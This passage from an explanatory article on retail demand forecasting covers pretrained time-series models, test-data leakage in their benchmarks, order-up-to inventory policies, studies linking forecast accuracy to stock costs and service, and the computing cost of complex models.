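The zero-shot model and the model trained on Amazon's data were about equally accurate, and each did better in about half of the 524 combinations of market and product group. Their errors must differ considerably for averaging the two to help this much. Some of the gain comes from the guardrails, which limit each forecast to a range based on past sales at a similar discount and don't let that range fall as discounts deepen. The guardrails alone removed 5.5 points of error when applied to the old production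 model.

These products sell far more than a product in one store. The average segment covers about ten products across a whole market, and, as with the Taobao segments, the errors are too low for these to be slow sellers. The guardrails would also need redesigning for slow sellers. If the range comes from daily sales, including days without any, both limits are zero for a product that sells on one day in ten. The system widens the range only as far as the product's own average in that discount band, so a slow product that happened to sell nothing on its ten promotion days would get a forecast of zero for the next promotion. Pooling promotion effects was meant to prevent this error.

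### When the test data were in the training data

Forecasters normally keep a test fair by fitting a model on earlier sales and testing it on later ones. This is not enough for a pretrained model, because its developers may have already trained it on the test sales, a problem called leakage. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced 401 data sets through the publications of 22 pretrained models and found that only 6% had never been used to train any of the models. Copies of the same data often circulate under different names, scales and time intervals, so even careful developers can miss an overlap.

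Leaked evaluation data can greatly improve a pretrained model's scores. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment with two versions of the Moirai model, one of which had 0.1% of the evaluation data in its training set. That version's percentage error was lower than the clean version's by 8 points at short horizons, 15 at medium horizons and 29 at long horizons. The gap was 4 points for the smallest network and 34 for the largest. Leakage may not explain the whole gap, because the two versions were trained on different collections of data. In a published benchmark with three contaminated data sets, pretrained models led by at least 47% on those three and by 0.3–14% on the rest.

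Leakage can also be indirect, when a model trains on other series that cover the test dates. In one experiment, forecasters withheld ridership on the Madrid metro and trained on the city's buses, trains and roads. The average error on the metro was 248 when the training data included the test period and 439 when it ended before then. Meyer and colleagues found a smaller effect when only seven of 484 training series were related to the test series. They forecast a US stock index through the 2020 crash, and including other countries' indices for that year cut the error from about 217 to 190 points in the months around the crash.

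Favorita and M5, the main public sources of product-store sales, are both compromised as tests for at least some models because those models trained on them. According to the documentation that Schoess and von Wangenheim checked, seven of their 12 models trained on sources that include Favorita, and five on sources that include M5. Moirai-2.0 and TimesFM-2.5, which both had M5 in their training sources, made the two best M5 point forecasts, beating the simple reference by 0.013 and 0.010. The best of the six models that excluded M5 beat it by only 0.002. Leaving out the models that trained on Favorita lowers the largest gain on that dataset from 0.023 to 0.016.

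Leakage would produce this pattern, but the pattern is not proof of leakage. Of the other three models with M5 in their training sources, one gained 0.002 and two fell well below the reference. Excluding M5 does not prevent indirect leakage, since a model may have trained on Favorita sales or web traffic from May and June 2016, the dates of the M5 test. Such overlap would help most with total sales, which move with holidays and the general level of trade, and little with a product whose daily sales are almost entirely random.

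Direct leakage is more of a risk for slow products, because a large network could in principle memorise the days on which a product sold. For products selling 0.1 units a day, forecasting the true rate gives an RMSSE of 0.707. A pretrained model that scored far below that on many such products would either have detected clustering in their sales or have been trained on the test data.

Meyer and colleagues recommend testing on new data from after the training cut-off of every model in the comparison. Public benchmarks rarely do this, but a retailer can by choosing a version of the model, waiting until enough of its own sales have accumulated after the release, and scoring the forecasts against a simple baseline and a global model trained on its own products. Testing on private sales from before the release prevents direct leakage, but indirect leakage is still possible because the developers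 may have trained on other series from the same months.

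## Whether better forecasts improve stock decisions

A retailer can test forecasting methods on its own sales to find the one with the lowest error. But stores use the forecast to decide how much to order, and they can order only whole units, so for slow sellers many improvements in the forecast don't change the order after rounding.

### From a forecast to an order

Many replenishment systems use an order-up-to policy, which works like this:

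1. Forecast the distribution of demand over the lead time, the wait between placing an order and receiving it. If the store reviews its stock only once a week, add that week.
2. Choose a service target, such as meeting all demand in 95% of lead times, and find the smallest whole number of units that achieves it.
3. Subtract the units on the shelf and the units already on order.
4. Order the difference, rounded up to full packs if the supplier sells only packs.

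A retailer can also set the target from costs. If a lost sale costs cₛ and an unsold unit costs cₕ, stocking to the cₛ ÷ (cₛ + cₕ) quantile of demand gives the lowest expected cost for a single period, so a 95% target makes sense when a lost sale costs 19 times as much as an unsold unit. Zalando (2026), the online fashion retailer, simulates the costs instead. It draws 12 weeks of demand from its probabilistic forecast and picks the reorder point and order size with the lowest total cost of storage, handling, returns and lost sales.

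Suppose a store waits seven days for a delivery of vacuum-cleaner bags and forecasts sales of 0.1 a day, or 0.7 units while it waits. If demand follows a Poisson distribution, one unit covers it 84.4% of the time and two units cover it 96.6% of the time, so the store stocks two. A better model then raises the forecast by 14%, to 0.8 units. Two units still cover demand 95.3% of the time, so the better forecast doesn't change how many the store stocks.

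Near a threshold, a much smaller correction can change the stock target. If the forecast rises 4%, from 0.80 to 0.83 units, two units cover only 94.8% of cases, so the store needs a third unit, which raises coverage to 99.0%.

The table shows the gaps between thresholds for a 95% target. The last column is calculated assuming that products are spread evenly over each range and that a correction raises every forecast by 14%.

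| Units needed | Expected demand over the lead time | Products that then need another unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05–0.36 | 15% |
| 2 | 0.36–0.82 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.82–1.37 | 31% |
| 6 | 2.61–3.29 | 61% |

Forecast errors matter less when lead times are short and sales are slow. With next-day delivery, one unit is the right stock for any product that sells between 0.05 and 0.36 units a day, a sevenfold range. Forecast errors matter far more for an order that has to last a month.

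Pack sizes further weaken the link between forecasts and stock decisions. If the bags come in packs of six, the store orders six whether its target is two or three. The higher target only makes it reorder one sale, or about ten days, earlier.

### Simulated costs on retail sales

Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025), in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, simulated order-up-to policies on the M5 data with quantile forecasts from popular methods, and added up the costs of holding stock, placing orders and losing sales. Accuracy mattered more when holding stock cost about as much as or more than losing sales. When losing sales cost more than holding stock, the most accurate method was not necessarily the best for the retailer, especially for intermittent products and for short lead times and review periods.

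The thresholds above probably explain part of this, since short lead times and slow sales both put products in the wide ranges. The direction of the error matters too. Even if a lost sale costs five times as much as an unsold unit, squared and absolute error count being one unit short the same as having one too many. Lost sales cost more than unsold units for any retailer with a good reason to aim for 95% service.

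*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) is more favourable to complex models. It compares seven forecasting methods on the M5 data and reports that two neural networks significantly reduced inventory costs and met more demand than statistical baselines did. However, it uses newsvendor models, which in their basic form plan each selling period separately. An unsold pack of vacuum-cleaner bags stays on the shelf for weeks, so a one-period calculation gives only a rough estimate of its cost.

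The VN2 Inventory Planning Challenge ranked entrants directly on cost. For six weeks they placed weekly orders for 599 grocery product-store series, in which 43% of past weeks had no sales. Orders took two weeks to arrive. Each lost sale cost €1 and each unit left at the end of a week cost €0.20, so the formula above gives a target of 83%. Szabłowski (2026), in *One Global Model, Many Behaviors*, describes the winning entry. It forecast the next three weeks with boosted trees trained on all the series, treating out-of-stock weeks as missing, and then calculated each order:

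1. Round each week's forecast to a whole number.
2. Take the stock on hand, add the deliveries due in the first two weeks and subtract the forecast sales for those weeks.
3. Set the target for the third week at its forecast plus 0.967 × φ × √forecast. The 0.967 comes from the 83% target, and φ is a single number tuned to minimise cost on past data.
4. Order the difference between the target and the projected stock.

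The winner's total cost was €3,763, 13.2% below the €4,334 of the organisers' benchmark, which combined a moving-average forecast with a rule of holding four weeks' stock. The winner changed both the forecast and the ordering rule, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from the shared model.

The rule also handles the slowest-selling products badly. A weekly forecast below 0.5 rounds to zero, which makes the safety margin zero too, so the store never orders the product. At the contest's costs, a single-week calculation supports stocking one unit of any product that sells more than about 0.18 units a week, and the slowest products in the contest averaged about 0.3. A retailer copying this design should round the target instead of the forecast.

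### When accurate forecasts fill fewer orders

In *Accuracy Is Not Service*, Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026) tested 38 forecasting methods with the same ordering rule, using a spare-parts contractor's records in which 70% of the monthly values were zero. They replayed 20,330 real orders and counted an order as filled only if every part in it was available. The more accurate methods tended to fill fewer orders (rank correlation −0.555).

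The table shows some of the methods. The error is the absolute error in total demand over six months, relative to a forecast that repeats the average of the last three months. Stock is relative to the naive method's.

| Method | Error | Orders filled | Stock held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 0.80 | 56% | 0.96 |
| Chronos-Bolt (small), pretrained | 0.90 | 57% | 0.54 |
| TimesFM, pretrained | 1.04 | 54% | 0.37 |
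| Naive | 1.15 | 63% | 1.00 |
| TSB | 1.51 | 79% | 1.22 |
| Moirai, pretrained | 3.32 | 72% | 1.38 |
| Croston's method | 3.38 | 86% | 1.42 |
| ADIDA, which forecasts totals over longer periods | 3.55 | 91% | 1.49 |

Much of this comes from the error measure. Absolute error again favours forecasting zero, because a part needed at random, on average 0.1 times a month, has no demand in 55% of six-month periods. But the ordering rule multiplies the forecast rate by seven months and adds a safety margin, so a low forecast leads to a low stock target. In a sample of 500 parts, TimesFM under-forecast a year's demand by an average of 8.3 units per part, while Croston's method over-forecast it by 8.9. The excess acted as safety stock on top of the rule's own margin.

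Croston's method held nearly four times as much stock as TimesFM, so the comparison is partly between a policy that holds a lot of stock and one that holds little. Chin and colleagues tested this by giving each method the safety margin that minimised its own costs. The correlation weakened to −0.28 and was no longer statistically significant. They also multiplied TimesFM's forecasts by factors from 0.5 to 2, which raised the share of demand periods served in full from 52% to 72% and the value of the stock tenfold. Forecasts were most accurate at a factor of 0.75, but service was worse than with the unadjusted forecasts.

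With almost the same error and almost the same total stock, Croston's method filled 86% of orders and Moirai filled 72%. Croston's forecasts evidently led to a better distribution of stock among the parts, which this error metric does not measure. Forecasters could instead measure pinball loss at the service target, for total demand over the lead time. Kourentzes et al. (2019), in *Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning*, go further, choosing a model's parameters by their effect on inventory results under the company's own ordering policy.

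It is unclear how far this reversal applies to shops. The all-or-nothing orders did not cause it, because scoring each part separately gave a similar correlation of −0.58. The correlation was −0.17 on the Royal Air Force spare parts and +0.36 on 250 items from the M5 data, where better accuracy went with better service. The M5 items had no sales in about 5% of the test months, as would a product that sells 0.1 units a day at random. In monthly data, such a product therefore resembles the M5 items more than the spare parts. But the researchers used monthly data and a six-month lead time, whereas stores often reorder within days, and Theodorou and colleagues found that accuracy mattered less when reordering is that quick.

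### What the extra accuracy costs to compute

Exponential-smoothing software normally fits several versions of the method to each series and keeps the best. In *Wielding Occam's razor*, Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) examined how many versions a retailer needs. They forecast 13 successive 28-day periods for the 28,298 M5 product-store series with more than two years of data, and compared the results with those of an ensemble of 110 LightGBM models built like the competition winner's. The last column gives their estimate of the computing cost of one billion forecasts, about what Walmart's stores need, at $0.05 per processor-hour.

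| Method | RMSSE | Seconds per series | Cost of one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM ensemble | 0.717 | 0.710 | $9,850 |
| Exponential smoothing, six versions | 0.713 | 0.603 | $8,400 |
| Exponential smoothing, four versions | 0.714 | 0.416 | $5,800 |

Dropping two versions raised the error by 0.1% and cut computing time by 31%. The LightGBM ensemble took the longest and was slightly less accurate than either, although the M5 winner beat exponential smoothing by 3.4% at this level. Petropoulos and colleagues point out that they used 13 test periods instead of one, weighted all series equally, used different smoothing software and left out the winner's recursive models. Their list of inputs also contains no prices, which the winner used. The test therefore shows that a simplified copy of the winning design is not worth the extra computing time, but it is weaker evidence about the full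 design.

Replacing the ensemble with the four versions would save about $211,000 a year with weekly forecasts and $1.48 million with daily ones. Across a billion product-store series, the larger saving is only 0.15 cents per series per year. If a lost sale costs the retailer $1, the ensemble would pay for its extra computing by preventing one lost sale a year for roughly every 680 series. Computing cost is therefore a good reason to drop a complex model only if the model does not improve stock decisions, which this study did not simulate.

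### Small gains over a large catalogue

Supporters of shared models reply that small improvements add up over millions of products. Rounding orders to whole units does not refute this. If a million product-store series each need about two units and a model corrects forecasts that were 14% too low, about 780,000 orders stay the same. The benefit comes from the other 220,000, which get a third unit.

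A small gain in RMSSE can also come from a large correction to a forecast. If a product sells 0.1 units a day, a forecast of 0.15 scores almost as well as the true rate, but over a seven-day lead time it raises the stock needed from two units to three.

Partial pooling gives a rough idea of how much sharing information across products could improve stock decisions. For the product that sells 0.1 units a day, with 100 days of history and a seven-day lead time, the right stock is two units. If the store uses the product's own average rate, it will choose two units 63% of the time, three or more 30% and one 7%. If it uses the pooled estimate from the gamma-distributed group, it will choose two units 76% of the time, three or more 21% and one 3%. This example favours pooling because the product's true rate equals the group's average.

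The other reply is that one shared model is easier to run than thousands of local ones. Szabłowski argues that tuning a model for each series is costly and hard to maintain, and *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (2022) makes the related point that a method needing an expert's supervision may cost more than an automated one that uses far more computing. This is a strong argument against hand-tuned local models, but exponential smoothing and TSB already run automatically. Szabłowski also warns that the winning shared model may need frequent retraining in everyday use because it relies on product and store labels. Wellens, Boute and Udenio (2024) write in *Simplifying tree-based methods for retail sales forecasting with explanatory variables* that simple statistical methods remain standard in retail partly because the best machine-learning methods are often too complex to implement.

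A shared model also saves less computing than its supporters claim. They say that a retailer can train it once and then forecast many series over many periods, while local models need fitting every time. Fotios Petropoulos and Evangelos Spiliotis reply in the journal Foresight (2025) that local models don't need fitting every time either. In their tests on nearly 50,000 series, choosing a new version of exponential smoothing every four to eight months worked best for most series. Between those dates, updating only the model's starting values took very little computation. They expect the two approaches to need comparable computing, because a retailer would probably retrain a shared model at least once a year anyway.

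When a model shared across products fails, it can also disrupt the orders for many products at once, whereas a local model's errors affect only one product in one store. In the label manufacturer's test, the shared DeepAR network gave all 1,200 products nearly the same forecast, and an automatic ordering system would have used all of those forecasts to place orders.
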